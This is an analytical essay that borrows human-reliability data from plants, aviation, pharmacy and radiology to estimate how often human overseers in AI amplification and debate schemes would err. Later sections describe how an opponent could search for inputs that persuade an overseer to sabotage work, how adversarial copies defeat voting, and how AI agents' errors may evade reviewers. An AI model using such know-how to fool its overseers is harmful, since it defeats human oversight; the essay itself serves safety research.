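A pilot who mishears a new frequency, or never receives it, drops out of contact, so the effects of the error can last much longer than a radio exchange. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) cites reports in which airliners were out of contact with a controller for 16 minutes on average, and private aircraft for 25. In the reports on events around Kansas City, 22% of cases were attributed to the controller not giving the new frequency, 14% to the controller giving a wrong one, and 13% to the pilot. Lennertz and colleagues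 warn that voluntary reports cannot show how often such problems occur, a problem Voska and O'Brien also had with plant reports.

### Building and checking spreadsheets

Building a spreadsheet is closer to an overseer's work than giving a readback, which takes a few seconds and has one correct answer. The spreadsheet's author has to decide what to calculate as well as type it correctly, and a mistake can go unnoticed.

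In *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* (1998), Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii collected evidence that when people build spreadsheets in experiments, typically between 1% and 5% of the cells contain an error. This is well above the rates for practised work in a control room. At 2% per cell, a sheet with 100 formulas has an 87% chance of containing at least one error, if the errors are independent.

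Panko also tested how well people find other people's errors. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), 60 students searched a spreadsheet that Panko had seeded with eight errors. They found 63% of the errors working alone, then 83% working in groups of three.

If each student had an independent 63% chance of spotting each error, at least one of three students would spot it 95% of the time. The groups' lower result suggests that the students tended to miss the same errors. They had first searched separately, so the most likely cause is that some errors are hard to see. Copies of one overseer are far more alike than three students, so adding a second and third copy would presumably help even less.

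### Pharmacies and the second pair of eyes

Pharmacy work combines procedure and judgement. Staff read a prescription, pick the drug, count it and label it, and in many pharmacies a second person checks the result.

Flynn, Barker and Carnahan (2003), in *National Observational Study of Prescription Dispensing Accuracy and Safety in 50 Pharmacies*, compared 4,481 filled prescriptions with the original orders. They found 77 errors (1.7%), five of them clinically important. The pharmacies had missed these errors in whatever checks they normally made.

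*How Many Hospital Pharmacy Medication Dispensing Errors Go Undetected?* (Cina, Gandhi and colleagues, 2006) measured how often pharmacists at one hospital caught technicians' errors. The technicians filled 140,755 doses and made an error in 3.6% of them. The pharmacists who checked the doses caught 79% of the errors, so about 0.75% of all doses would have left the pharmacy with a mistake.

The pharmacists therefore missed 21% of the errors, about twice THERP's nominal HEP for a checker but well within its bounds. The students who searched Panko's spreadsheet alone missed 37%, also within those bounds. THERP's description of checking as unreliable seems about right, though it may slightly overstate how reliable checkers are.

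The check removed nearly four-fifths of the errors, so it was still worth having. But it did not cut the error rate from a few per cent to one in 1,000, as an analyst might hope when multiplying two small human error probabilities.

### Reading medical images

Among tasks with large counts, expert image reading is the closest to pure judgement. The Swedish mammography trial covered about 106,000 women, and in one group two radiologists read each image without AI. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* that these radiologists detected 73.8% of cancers. The other 26.2% were not necessarily reading errors.

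The rest are interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. Some of these tumours were probably too small to see at the screening or had not begun to grow, and others may have been hidden by dense tissue. No reader, however careful, could have found such tumours in the image, so counting them as errors overstates the failure rate.

The percentage also leaves some errors out. If a radiologist overlooks a visible but slow-growing cancer, and it causes no symptoms before the next screening, nobody records a miss. The other half of the trial gives an idea of how common this is. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, and interval cancers were 12% less common in their group. For groups of equal size, these figures imply that the pairs without AI found only about 78 cancers for every 100 found with AI support. Most of the missing 22 would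 never have shown up as interval cancers.

So the 26.2% includes cancers that nobody could have seen and leaves out many visible ones. It may be close to the true miss rate for visible cancers, but only by coincidence. The 29% is also approximate, because the drop in interval cancers was not statistically significant.

Another approach is to have experts read the same image twice. In *Abdominal and Pelvic Computed Tomography (CT) Interpretation*, Abujudeh and colleagues (2010) had three experienced radiologists reinterpret scans without seeing the earlier reports. They had major disagreements with a colleague's report in 26% of cases and with their own earlier reports in 32%. The disagreements included missed findings and differences of opinion about whether something had changed or what to recommend.

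The radiologists' reversals are a problem for any test of a consultation that relies on the same overseer's second thoughts. The radiologists were not given more time for the second reading, so it was no more authoritative than the first. Still, if experts reverse themselves this often on difficult material, either the failure rate for judgement is very high or many questions have no single answer that a careful person reliably gives. Both are probably true to some extent.

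### Code review and reverted changes

Software companies keep excellent records of who changed what, which should make programming a good place to count errors. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output using AI. Pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, doubled per developer, and the share later reverted did not rise.

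This is mildly reassuring about gross failures. If reviewers had begun to wave through changes that broke the product, somebody would probably have noticed and undone them. It says much less about the faults that reviewers missed:

- A revert happens only after somebody has found the fault, so an undiscovered fault counts as a success.
- Developers often repair a fault with a further change and leave the original in place.
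- Security holes and rare crashes can take years to appear, long after a study has ended.

Another problem, specific to this firm, is that people with twice as many changes to look after may have less time to find what is wrong with each one. Faults could then increase while the share of changes reverted stayed flat. Even with a flat share, doubling the number of changes doubles the number reverted.

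A better measure would be to plant known faults in proposed changes, as Panko did with spreadsheets, and count how many the reviewers catch.

### Experiments with divided questions

The ideal evidence would come from people who answer pieces of a larger question, as the overseers in HCH do. Ought, a non-profit research group, ran experiments of this kind. In one, programmers took turns working on a problem, each for a few minutes and with only the notes left by earlier programmers. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought showed each participant a single step of a short argument about a film review, without the review or the other steps.

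The participants could identify some invalid arguments by rejecting an implausible step. But they disagreed a good deal about which steps were valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of a few steps. Some of the disagreement may have come from unclear instructions, which practice could improve.

This work does not seem to have produced an error rate per consultation. The participants judged steps written by someone else. They did not choose subquestions or combine the answers, which is where an overseer might make most of the mistakes. Still, the disagreement suggests that short, isolated questions are not necessarily easy. Removing the context takes away distractions, but also information that a person would use to notice a mistake.

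### Procedure and judgement compared

The table collects the main counts. The rates have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable from row to row.

| Task | Rate | Denominator | Were errors caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating the right control, German plants | 0.16% | Control operations | Only after they had caused an event |
| Following a long procedure with tick boxes | 0.38% | Opportunities to skip the step | Only after they had caused an event |
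| Forgetting a step that is seldom performed | 3% | Occasions for the step | Only after they had caused an event |
| Tower radio messages | Under 1% | Controllers' messages | Not known |
| Readbacks with a wrong item, between airports | 4.0% | Pilots' responses | Not known |
| Filling hospital doses | 3.6% | Doses | Pharmacists caught 79% |
| Dispensing in 50 pharmacies | 1.7% | Prescriptions | These errors had passed the usual checks |
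| Building a spreadsheet | 1% to 5% | Cells | One inspector finds about 63% |
| Two radiologists reading mammograms | 26.2% not detected | Cancers found at screening or before the next one | Doctors diagnosed them later |
| Rereading one's own CT reports | 32% major disagreement | Scans | No independent answer to check against |

Practised procedures have error rates of a few per thousand or less. Tasks that require some interpretation mostly have error rates of a few per cent, and the hardest judgements reach tens of per cent. Moving from procedure to judgement thus appears to raise the error rate by a factor of ten to a hundred.

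Part of that difference comes from the denominators. The mammography figure is a rate per cancer, and very few of the women screened had cancer. The rate of missed cancers per woman screened would be far below 1%. Both rates are known for the pharmacists, who missed 21% of the faulty doses but let through a fault in only 0.75% of all doses. An overseer who checks subanswers would also have two very different failure rates, one per wrong subanswer and one per consultation. The rate per consultation would depend heavily on how often the subanswers were wrong.

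Familiarity also accounts for some of the difference. The plant workers did as badly as the radiologists on a step they hardly ever performed, even though the step required only memory, not judgement. The procedural tasks with the lowest error rates are also the ones that people had repeated hundreds or thousands of times, so these counts cannot separate the effect of judgement from the effect of novelty. An overseer who sees each question only once would face both effects.

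## An estimate for one consultation of a careful overseer

Most of the counted tasks were shorter than a consultation or had a single right answer, so an estimate has to start by specifying one consultation. Suppose a hospital wants to know which of two suppliers to use. The question fills one page and sets six conditions, such as a budget and a delivery date. The overseer has an hour to read the page, choose ten subquestions, read the answers, write a reply and check it.

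The overseer is rested and experienced, and works alone at a screen without interruptions. The question is typical of the overseer's work. All ten subanswers are correct, so any error is the overseer's own. As before, the reply fails if the overseer would withdraw it after looking again when rested. Nobody has calibrated an HRA method on work like this, so each calculation below uses values from tasks that only resemble it.

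### Adding up small actions with THERP

A THERP-style breakdown needs several assumptions:

- Misreading a condition, or the main point of a subanswer, is as likely as misreading a meter (0.003).
- The overseer lists the six conditions and ten subanswers and ticks off each one while writing. Leaving one out is then as likely as skipping a step in a long procedure with tick boxes (also 0.003).
- Stress is at its best level, so the multiplier is 1, and the errors are independent of one another.
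- An independent checker would miss an error with probability 0.1. The overseer is checking their own work, so dependence is high and the probability rises to 0.55.

The overseer thus has 16 chances to misread something and 16 to leave something out. Before the check, the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.997³², or 0.092. At each chance, the probability that the overseer makes an error and the check misses it is 0.003 × 0.55 = 0.00165, so the probability that at least one error survives is 0.051. If somebody else made a fully independent check instead, that probability would be just under 0.01.

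Many surviving errors would not matter, because the overseer would recommend the same supplier anyway. If only one in five would make the overseer withdraw the reply if discovered, the failure probability falls from 0.051 to about 0.01. That fraction is a guess, and it changes the result as much as replacing the self-check with an independent check would.

This estimate still leaves out the decisions about which subquestions to ask and what the ten answers together imply. THERP has little on decisions, and the nearest value is the 0.01 for diagnosis that SPAR-H takes from it. If the overseer makes two such decisions and the check catches neither kind of mistake, the total rises from 0.01 to 0.03, or from 0.051 to 0.07 if every surviving error matters. In the lower estimate, two-thirds of the risk comes from these decisions, whose error probabilities have the weakest evidence.

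### The same hour in HEART and SPAR-H

In HEART, the result depends mostly on which task type the analyst chooses. The nominal HEP is 0.16 if the consultation counts as complex and 0.0004, 400 times lower, if it counts as completely familiar expert work. Each description fits part of the job, because the overseer may have done thousands of consultations and has time to correct mistakes, but has never seen this question before. The uncertainty bounds for the two types do not overlap. An analyst who rejected both would use HEART's catch-all value of 0.03.

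Working conditions then raise the figure. The overseer seldom learns whether a reply was right, so an analyst might put poor feedback at half its worst case, which multiplies the HEP by 2.5. Unclear standards at a quarter of their worst case would double it. The combined factor of 5 gives 0.002 for the familiar task, 0.15 for the catch-all and 0.8 for the complex task. The 0.8 is hard to believe, because it means a rested expert would get four replies in five wrong. The description of a complex task probably already covers some of the difficulty that the conditions add.

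In SPAR-H, the thinking counts as diagnosis, with a starting error probability of 0.01, and the writing counts as action, with a starting error probability of 0.001. If the question is moderately complex, the error probability for the thinking doubles to 0.02 and the total is 0.021. If it is highly complex, the total is 0.051.

The time available can change this estimate a good deal. Whaley and colleagues have the analyst set aside time for the action first and give the rest to diagnosis. If writing and checking take 15 minutes of an hour, 45 remain for thinking. If the overseer would normally need all 45, the HEP for thinking stays the same. If 30 would normally be enough, it falls tenfold, which lowers the total for the moderately complex question from 0.021 to 0.003. An analyst who has not estimated the thinking time separately should not lower the HEP for extra time.

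| Method | Favourable assumptions | Middle | Unfavourable assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| THERP | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| HEART, before adjustment | 0.0004 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| SPAR-H | 0.003 | 0.021 | 0.051 |

The estimates in the middle column are less reassuring than they look. THERP and SPAR-H agree partly because both totals contain the same value for diagnosis, and HEART's 0.03 is its default for tasks that fit none of its descriptions. *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020), a review for Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, found that methods for identifying and quantifying errors of thinking were not yet fully developed. It recommends putting more weight on evidence that designers have looked for possible errors and reduced them.

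### A range from 1% to 10%

The lowest figure in the range, HEART's 0.0004, is not credible for this consultation. In the counted data, German plant operators used the wrong control at four times that rate, 0.0016, when performing a single practised action. An hour of reading, choosing and weighing can hardly be more reliable than one turn of a switch.

The highest figure is harder to dismiss. Tasks that required interpretation mostly had failure rates of a few per cent, and a consultation contains several acts of interpretation. If each had a 1% chance of failure, ten would give a failure rate of nearly 10%. The radiologists had major disagreements with their own earlier reports in 32% of cases, although it is less meaningful to call these failures when the same expert might give either answer on a different day.

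A defensible range for ordinary error in this consultation is therefore 0.01 to 0.1. This range reflects a judgement about which estimates deserve weight and is not a statistical confidence interval. A much smaller consultation, such as checking whether a delivery date falls before a deadline, could plausibly have an error rate near 0.001. The error rate for hard questions with no agreed method could exceed 0.1. A tree that breaks questions into very simple pieces would have a higher proportion of small consultations, but also many more consultations in total.

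### Floors under claimed reliability

Analysts have long distrusted very low HEPs, and many refuse to go below a fixed value. In NARA, analysts replace an extremely low calculated probability with one of Barry Kirwan's human performance limiting values, which depend on the circumstances. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010) describes such a value as a placeholder for causes of failure that nobody has thought of. In MERMOS, analysts instead add a residual probability of between 0.00001 and 0.0001 to the probability of the failures they can identify.

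EPRI proposed its own values for a simple action after an accident has begun:

| Circumstances | Lowest HEP |
|---|---|
| Little time, or a risk of distraction | 0.0001 |
| Familiar action, plenty of time, clear procedures, chances to correct mistakes | 0.00001 |
| The same, with far more time than the crew needs and many signs that it must act | 0.000001 |

EPRI says that the existing floors rest on their authors' judgements and expectations, not on objective evidence. It surveyed American utilities and received seven replies. Four reported no floor for a single action, and the other three used 0.001, 0.00001 and 0.000001. The choice of floor seldom mattered, because the usual methods rarely give such low values. At the utility that used 0.00001, the floor replaced the calculated HEP in 3 of 253 cases.

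Floors matter more when analysts multiply several HEPs. NRC guidance from 2005 suggests that the joint probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence should not fall below about 0.00001, because analysts can rarely rule out every other shared cause. The people who wrote the guidance told Whaley and colleagues that they had wanted to make analysts think about dependence and had not intended a hard limit, but many analysts treated the figure as one.

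A floor can also be too high. In some accidents at a boiling water reactor, the crew has tens of hours to start cooling a large pool of water that absorbs the reactor's heat. Analysts typically assign an HEP of about 0.00001 to failing to do so, and EPRI argues that even this may exaggerate the risk. An inflated value can make an unlikely failure look like a major hazard and draw attention away from real ones.

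*Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes a new way to analyse dependence that EPRI published in 2025. The new method still includes a minimum joint probability to allow for causes the analysis has missed, because the industry's standard requires one.

These floors are too low to affect an HEP of 0.01 to 0.1, but they do affect the claim that several copies of an overseer will almost never be wrong together. If each copy fails with probability 0.01, multiplying the probabilities for three copies gives one in a million, a tenth of the NRC's suggested minimum. EPRI would treat human failures as independent only if the actions served different safety functions, happened at different times and had a successful action between them. Three copies answering the same question at the same moment meet none of these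 conditions.

### From one consultation to a whole tree

If each consultation fails with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, the probability that *N* consultations contain at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

| Consultations | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 63% | 1.0% |
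| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

At a failure rate of one in 1,000, a thousand consultations have a 63% chance of containing at least one error. Even at one in 100,000, a million consultations contain ten errors on average. No evidence about human judgement supports a rate low enough to keep a very large tree of consultations free of errors.

If the copies are dependent, the average number of errors is still *N* × *p*, but the errors come in clusters. In an extreme case, a thousand copies receive the same question and all give the same answer. At *p* = 0.001, there is then a 99.9% chance of no errors and a 0.1% chance of a thousand.

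An error somewhere in the tree need not spoil the final answer. The overseer one level up may notice it, or the faulty subanswer may concern a minor point. Suppose that a wrong subanswer makes the reply above it wrong with probability *q*. In the tree described earlier, every overseer asks ten subquestions and there are five levels below the top. If *q* is the same everywhere and the errors are independent, the answer at the top is wrong with these probabilities:

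| Failure rate per consultation | *q* = 0.05 | *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 1.9% | 40% |

When *q* is 0.05, the top answer is only about twice as likely to be wrong as a single consultation, although the tree contains 111,111 consultations. When *q* is 0.2, errors roughly double at each level until they become common. The threshold is *q* = 0.1, where the error passed up from ten subquestions neither grows nor shrinks from one level to the next. The hospital pharmacists missed 21% of the technicians' errors. An overseer who noticed no more than they did would have a *q* above 0.1, unless at least half of the missed errors were harmless.

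### Christiano's argument about combining unreliable parts

Christiano raises the same problem for amplification. Suppose each decision is bad with probability 1%, and one bad decision makes the combined result bad. A combination of ten decisions is then bad almost 10% of the time. The AI learns to imitate that combination, and the next round combines ten of the AI's decisions, which raises the failure rate to 63%. A third round fails almost every time, and a much lower initial rate only delays this.

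Christiano's proposed remedy, reliability amplification, aims to build a more reliable decision-maker from several copies of one that usually works. Three copies discuss a question, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it finds acceptable, and the procedure chooses at random among the proposals with the most votes.

Let ε be the probability that a copy is bad. The probability that two or more of the three copies are bad is about 3ε², or 3 in a million if ε is 0.001. The probability that exactly one is bad is about 3ε, so this case matters far more. If the two good copies cannot tell good proposals from bad, the bad copy's proposal wins a third of the time, and the failure rate is still ε. If they let the bad proposal through only one time in ten, the failure rate falls from 0.001 to about 0.0003. Repeating the procedure could lower it further.

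Computer engineers use similar redundancy when they run a calculation three times and take the majority result. But a hard question, unlike a calculation, may have many good answers. Christiano imagines 99 good answers and one bad one, with each copy choosing at random. If copies that choose different good answers cannot agree, they may be unable to single out the bad one, and the failure rate stays at 1%. Plans that take several steps are harder still, because the copies have to understand the chosen plan well enough to continue it if the copy that proposed it fails.

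Voting makes the group more reliable but also somewhat less capable, because copies that spend part of their time criticising one another have less time for the question. Amplification has the opposite effect. Christiano considers it plausible, but not certain, that alternating voting and amplification would improve both reliability and capability.

The overseer's reliability also limits the result. The copies can correct a failure only if it affects some of them but not others. If they all share a habit or false belief that causes the failure, they will outvote anyone who is right. The AI's imitation adds further errors.

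### Why the failure in this argument is closer to a breakdown

The estimate of 0.01 to 0.1 does not apply to ε in these formulas. Christiano treats each copy as adversarial with probability ε and benign otherwise. An adversarial copy has stopped trying to help, which is much closer to a breakdown than to an ordinary error, and HRA does not count it.

An overseer who has misread a delivery date will probably accept a correction when another copy of the overseer points to the page with the date. An adversarial copy would try to persuade the others of the wrong date. Christiano's procedure could therefore work better against ordinary errors than against the adversarial failures it addresses, at least when the copies make different mistakes. Christiano expects it to fail if the adversarial copy is much cleverer than the others.

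Breakdowns are probably much rarer than ordinary errors. A slip needs only a moment's inattention, whereas sabotage requires a person to abandon a purpose they have usually held for years. Most people misread something every week and never deliberately wreck a colleague's work. As an illustration, Christiano supposes that a careful person might have an irresistible urge to do harm on one day in a million. A 40-year career has about 10,000 working days, so at that rate about one such person in a hundred would ever have the urge on a working day.

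That figure is an intuition and would be very difficult to test. Supporting a rate below 0.001 requires about 1,900 runs without a failure, and by the same calculation, supporting a rate below one in a million would require about 1.9 million. At an hour each, those runs would take more than 900 working years.

Whaley and colleagues' comparison with heart attacks is also relevant, because illness, intoxication or a mental crisis could make a person unreliable without any long-held wish to do harm. If the failure rate is as low as one in a million, such causes may account for most of it. Confusion might go unnoticed, whereas a heart attack would be obvious because no reply would arrive.

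Thornsbury and colleagues come closest to an HRA estimate for this kind of failure. Their method includes the possibility that a crew misjudges the situation so badly that it works towards the wrong goals. They recommend a probability of 0.0005 when less than an hour is available for recovery, and 0.00005 when more time is available, since extra staff may arrive and correct the crew. They believe that no combination of actions is immune to this failure. The higher value seems the better comparison for an overseer who works alone for an hour, because nobody arrives to help.

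These crews are still trying to protect the reactor, so they have not broken down in Christiano's sense. But an overseer who sincerely pursues the wrong goal may do as much damage as one who intends harm. If such failures count as breakdowns, a rate of one in a million looks optimistic. Thornsbury and colleagues measured neither value and describe the uncertainty as large.

A tree can also fail even if none of its overseers do. Christiano gives the example of one person who is asked what the user wants and another who is asked which behaviour would best satisfy those wants. Both may answer honestly, but together they may have built a system that pursues its own reading of the user's wishes and no longer defers to the user. A breakdown rate per consultation would not include this failure.

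### Systematic error in human judges

Recent work on scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge, focuses more on how human judges fail. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes modelling them with signal detection theory, which separates a judge's ability to distinguish good answers from bad ones and the judge's general tendency to accept or reject.

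An invented example shows why a single error rate can mislead. Suppose 5% of the answers a judge sees are wrong. A judge who accepts every answer has an error rate of 5%. A judge who catches four-fifths of the wrong answers but also rejects a tenth of the right ones has an error rate of 10.5%, about twice as high, even though the first judge catches no wrong answers at all. An HEP for an overseer who checks subanswers would therefore need to be split into two rates, one for accepting wrong subanswers and one for rejecting right ones.

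The judge's record on human work may not carry over to AI work either. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers AI agents that carry out safety research for people to review. It argues that the agents are likely to make mistakes unlike human ones, and may use arguments that people cannot evaluate. Training also favours the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents with the same training may make the same mistakes, so agreement between their results would be weaker evidence than agreement between human researchers. If this is right, a reviewer who catches 79% of colleagues' errors, as the pharmacists did, could catch a much smaller share of an AI's.

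Geoffrey Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) examines how much error a supervision scheme can tolerate. Irving considers debate, in which two AI systems argue about a claim and a person answers the small questions on which the argument depends. If the person's errors are random, the scheme can repeat a question and use the most common answer. If an error is systematic, repetition gives the same wrong answer, so the scheme has to rely on different questions.

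Irving assumes that the person is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. Unlike Christiano's ε, this one is an error rate. One AI system, Alice, defends the claim and another, Bob, attacks it. Bob may reject up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the person's answers to them with any others. In the ideal case, Alice wins only if her argument holds up whichever questions Bob rejects.

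A complete list of Bob's rejections would be far too long to write down. Irving therefore suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. A random sample of questions then shows whether Cliff rejects too many.

An HRA estimate doesn't seem to supply the missing ε. An ε of 0.05 is already above the logarithmic midpoint of the range for the hospital question, and at that value Bob could reject one question in twenty.

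It would be enough for Bob to reject every question that bears on one particular claim, since those are a tiny share of all possible questions. A reader raised this objection in the comments on Irving's post, and it suggests that even a modest error rate could leave Alice unable to defend many true claims.

Measuring ε is difficult too, because many of the questions have no known answer. One suggestion in the discussion is for researchers to compare the original answers to a sample of questions with those of expert teams who spend much longer on them. Another is to raise ε until debates stop producing useful work and then lower it a little. This would find the largest practical ε, which may be smaller than the person's true error rate.

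Irving also points out that ε is meaningful only for a specified set of questions. A person might be wrong on few of the questions that people normally ask, but trained debaters may ask very different ones, and the person could get almost all of those wrong.

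## Why an average error rate does not bound failure on rare or chosen inputs

Irving's warning about ε applies to every HEP. An HEP describes a person working on a particular mix of inputs, so it may no longer hold if the inputs change, even if the person doesn't. For instance, the range of 0.01 to 0.1 for the hospital consultation rests on the assumption that the question is typical of the overseer's work.

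### The rate as an average

Let P(*x*) be the probability that the next input is *x*, and let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the overseer fails on it. Then

HEP = Σ P(*x*) × *f*(*x*)

where the sum runs over every input that could arrive. P depends on whoever or whatever supplies the questions. Only *f* depends on the overseer.

Suppose an overseer fails on 1 in 1,000 plain questions and on 1 in 20 questions with a double negative. If 1% of questions contain a double negative, the HEP is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.0015. If questions from a new department raise that share to half, the HEP rises to 0.0255, about 17 times as high, although the overseer is no more careless or tired than before.

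An analyst who knows both values of *f* can recalculate the HEP for the new department. Performance shaping factors are a rough way to do this for whole classes of conditions. But the analyst needs a value of *f* for every kind of input in the new supply, and records of past work contain nothing about kinds that never came up.

### What the average does limit

If the mean failure probability is 0.001, at most 0.2% of ordinary inputs can have a failure probability of one half or more. With a larger share, those inputs alone would raise the mean above 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001. In general, by Markov's inequality, if the mean is *m*, the share of inputs with a failure probability of at least *t* cannot exceed *m*/*t*. In the hospital consultation, where the mean is between 0.01 and 0.1, the overseer could fail at least half the time on up to 2% of ordinary questions at the lower mean and up to 20%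 at the higher one.

The inequality limits how often troublesome inputs arrive, but not how many exist. There are about 10^4,431 ways to fill a page with 3,000 characters from a set of 30 letters and punctuation marks. Nearly all of these pages are gibberish that nobody will send, but the set also includes every argument that fits on one page. The overseer could fail on almost all of these pages without affecting the average.

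The limit weakens when the inputs come from a different source. If the new source makes no input more than *k* times as likely as before, each term in the sum grows at most *k*-fold, so the new failure rate is at most *k* times the old one. Someone who generates *n* ordinary questions and sends the most harmful one can make any given question at most *n* times as likely. If the failure rate starts at 0.001, choosing among 10 candidates can raise it to at most 0.01, and choosing among 100 can raise it to at most 0.1. With 1,000 candidates the limit is 1, which every possible failure rate satisfies.

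How close the rate comes to this limit depends on how the failures are spread over the inputs, which cannot be inferred from the average. One overseer with an HEP of 0.001 might have the same small chance of failing on every question. Another might answer 99.9% of questions perfectly and always fail on the remaining 0.1%. An opponent gains nothing by choosing which questions to put to the first overseer, but one who can recognise the questions the second always fails has a 63% chance of finding at least one among 1,000 random candidates.

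Researchers could tell these two overseers apart by asking them the same questions again some weeks later and checking whether each got the same ones wrong. Few of the error counts from real work include such a repeat.

### One bad input in ten million

Suppose an overseer ordinarily fails at a rate of 0.001, and one input in ten million is an argument that always persuades the overseer to sabotage the work. These inputs raise the overseer's human error probability from 0.001 to 0.0010001. Researchers would need about 100 billion consultations to detect this difference in the overall failure rate, because with fewer, the random variation in ordinary slips would be larger than the effect.

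The researchers would do better to count breakdowns separately, so that slips could not hide them. Even then, they could count a breakdown only if one occurred in their trials. If *n* trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. So 3,000 clean trials show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.001. The earlier Bayesian figure of 1,900 trials was lower because the Jeffreys prior gives extra weight to very low rates. Whichever method the researchers use, the result holds only for the source of inputs that they sampled.

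| Random inputs | Expected number of bad ones | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.0003 | 0.03% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 30 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 100 | Almost 100% |

A human overseer would probably never see such an input in their career. An AI that has learned to imitate the overseer might well answer a billion questions, and about 100 of them would be inputs of this kind even if nobody were attacking the system.

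An opponent needs to find only one input that makes the overseer fail. If one input in ten million does, a search through ten million random candidates has a 63% chance of finding one, as long as the opponent can tell when a candidate works. Testing each candidate on the real overseer would be slow and conspicuous. But an AI that imitates the overseer well would probably share the weakness, and an opponent with access to such an AI could test all ten million candidates in under three hours at 1,000 per second.

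Most searches for an input that causes failure are more efficient than blind trial. A combination lock with seven digits has ten million possible codes, and someone trying them blindly may need to try them all. If the lock clicks whenever one digit is right, 70 attempts are enough. In both cases, only one code in ten million opens the lock. An overseer who visibly wavers at a partly convincing argument gives an opponent the same kind of feedback as the click.

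### An honest operator and a malicious input

Swain and Guttmann exclude malevolent behaviour because the THERP handbook is about people who intend to do the correct thing and sometimes fail. They also list plant security, the part of plant work where staff have the most reason to expect an opponent, among the tasks they had not studied.

The exclusion covers an operator who wants to damage the plant, but not an honest operator who shuts a valve because an intruder has tampered with a meter. The honest operator intends to do the correct thing and so falls within the handbook's subject, but its tables are of little help. The nominal HEP of 0.003 for a meter is the chance of misreading it, and this operator correctly reads a meter that is wrong.

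Sabotage is harder to classify when a clever argument persuaded the overseer to commit it, because the overseer was honest before reading the argument and meant to do damage only afterward. An analyst who looked only at the final act would exclude it as malevolent, and the risk assessment would then omit a failure that the argument caused.

*Context and human reliability analysis* (Dougherty, 1993) distinguishes between mistakes, violations and sabotage. Someone who makes a mistake has the right goal but fails in diagnosis or planning. Someone who commits a violation also has the right goal but deliberately breaks a rule. A saboteur has a different goal.

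In 1985, operators at the Davis-Besse plant lost all feedwater to the steam generators. They skipped a drastic step that their procedure required because they expected another plan to work, and it did. The regulator shut the plant for 14 months over the violation, and the utility later changed the procedure to match what the operators had done. A person who breaks a rule may be using good judgement or may have been badly misled, and an observer may be unable to tell which at the time.

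Dougherty also argues that it is unfair to blame the operators at Three Mile Island for turning off the emergency cooling. A relief valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing coolant, but the water level the operators were watching was rising. The gauges that would have revealed the leak were on a back panel. Seven significant indications arrived in the 28 seconds after the valve opened. This accidental combination misled the operators about as effectively as a deliberate trick could have.

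### How ATHEANA looks for error-forcing contexts

Accidents of this kind led the NRC to develop ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis). A 1995 review had found 14 events in 41 months in which American operators wrongly bypassed or defeated a safety system, as the crew had at Three Mile Island.

The NRC's *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for A Technique for Human Event Analysis* (2000) rests on the premise that serious errors come mainly from error-forcing contexts, which are combinations of plant conditions and other influences that make an error very likely. The mental habits behind these errors are usually good ones. Experienced operators diagnose faults quickly by matching them to familiar patterns, which keeps their average error rate low but causes errors when an event differs subtly from the routine one it resembles.

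An analyst starts with the accident as the operators expect it to unfold and lists the wrong actions that would matter. The analyst then looks for weaknesses in what the operators know, expect and habitually do. *Evaluation of Human Error Probabilities for Post-Initiating Events* (Dawson, 2007) gives the example of an informal rule to act before the automatic system does, which makes a wrong intervention more likely than a habit of waiting would. Finally, the analyst searches for departures from the expected accident in which a wrong action would seem right. According to Dawson, no serious nuclear accident has developed from an expected scenario.

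ATHEANA calculates the probability of each human failure as

Σ P(context) × P(error given the context) × P(no recovery given both)

with one term for each context. This is the same average over inputs as before, except that the analyst has looked for the worst inputs and counted them separately. If the context makes an error virtually certain, the guidelines suggest starting with a probability of 0.5. If it has hardly any effect, the analyst can use an ordinary HRA method. For the cases between, the best source is the plant's training staff, who have seen crews face similar conditions.

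The probability of recovering from an error also depends on the context. At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators restricted emergency cooling for hours despite signs that this was a mistake.

In a trial of the method published in 1996, the NRC studied a small coolant leak in which a stuck relief valve makes the water level read wrongly. The crew concludes that the conditions for stopping the emergency pumps have been met, and turns them off. The estimated probability of this error was 0.00075. As an illustration, a context that arises in 0.15% of such leaks and causes the error half the time would give the same probability.

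### Why a chosen context has no fixed frequency

Under the guidelines, analysts should estimate P(context) from operating records if possible, and otherwise from engineering calculations or expert judgement. This is reasonable for a relief valve, because valves of a given type stick at a fairly steady rate that does not depend on what the operators believe.

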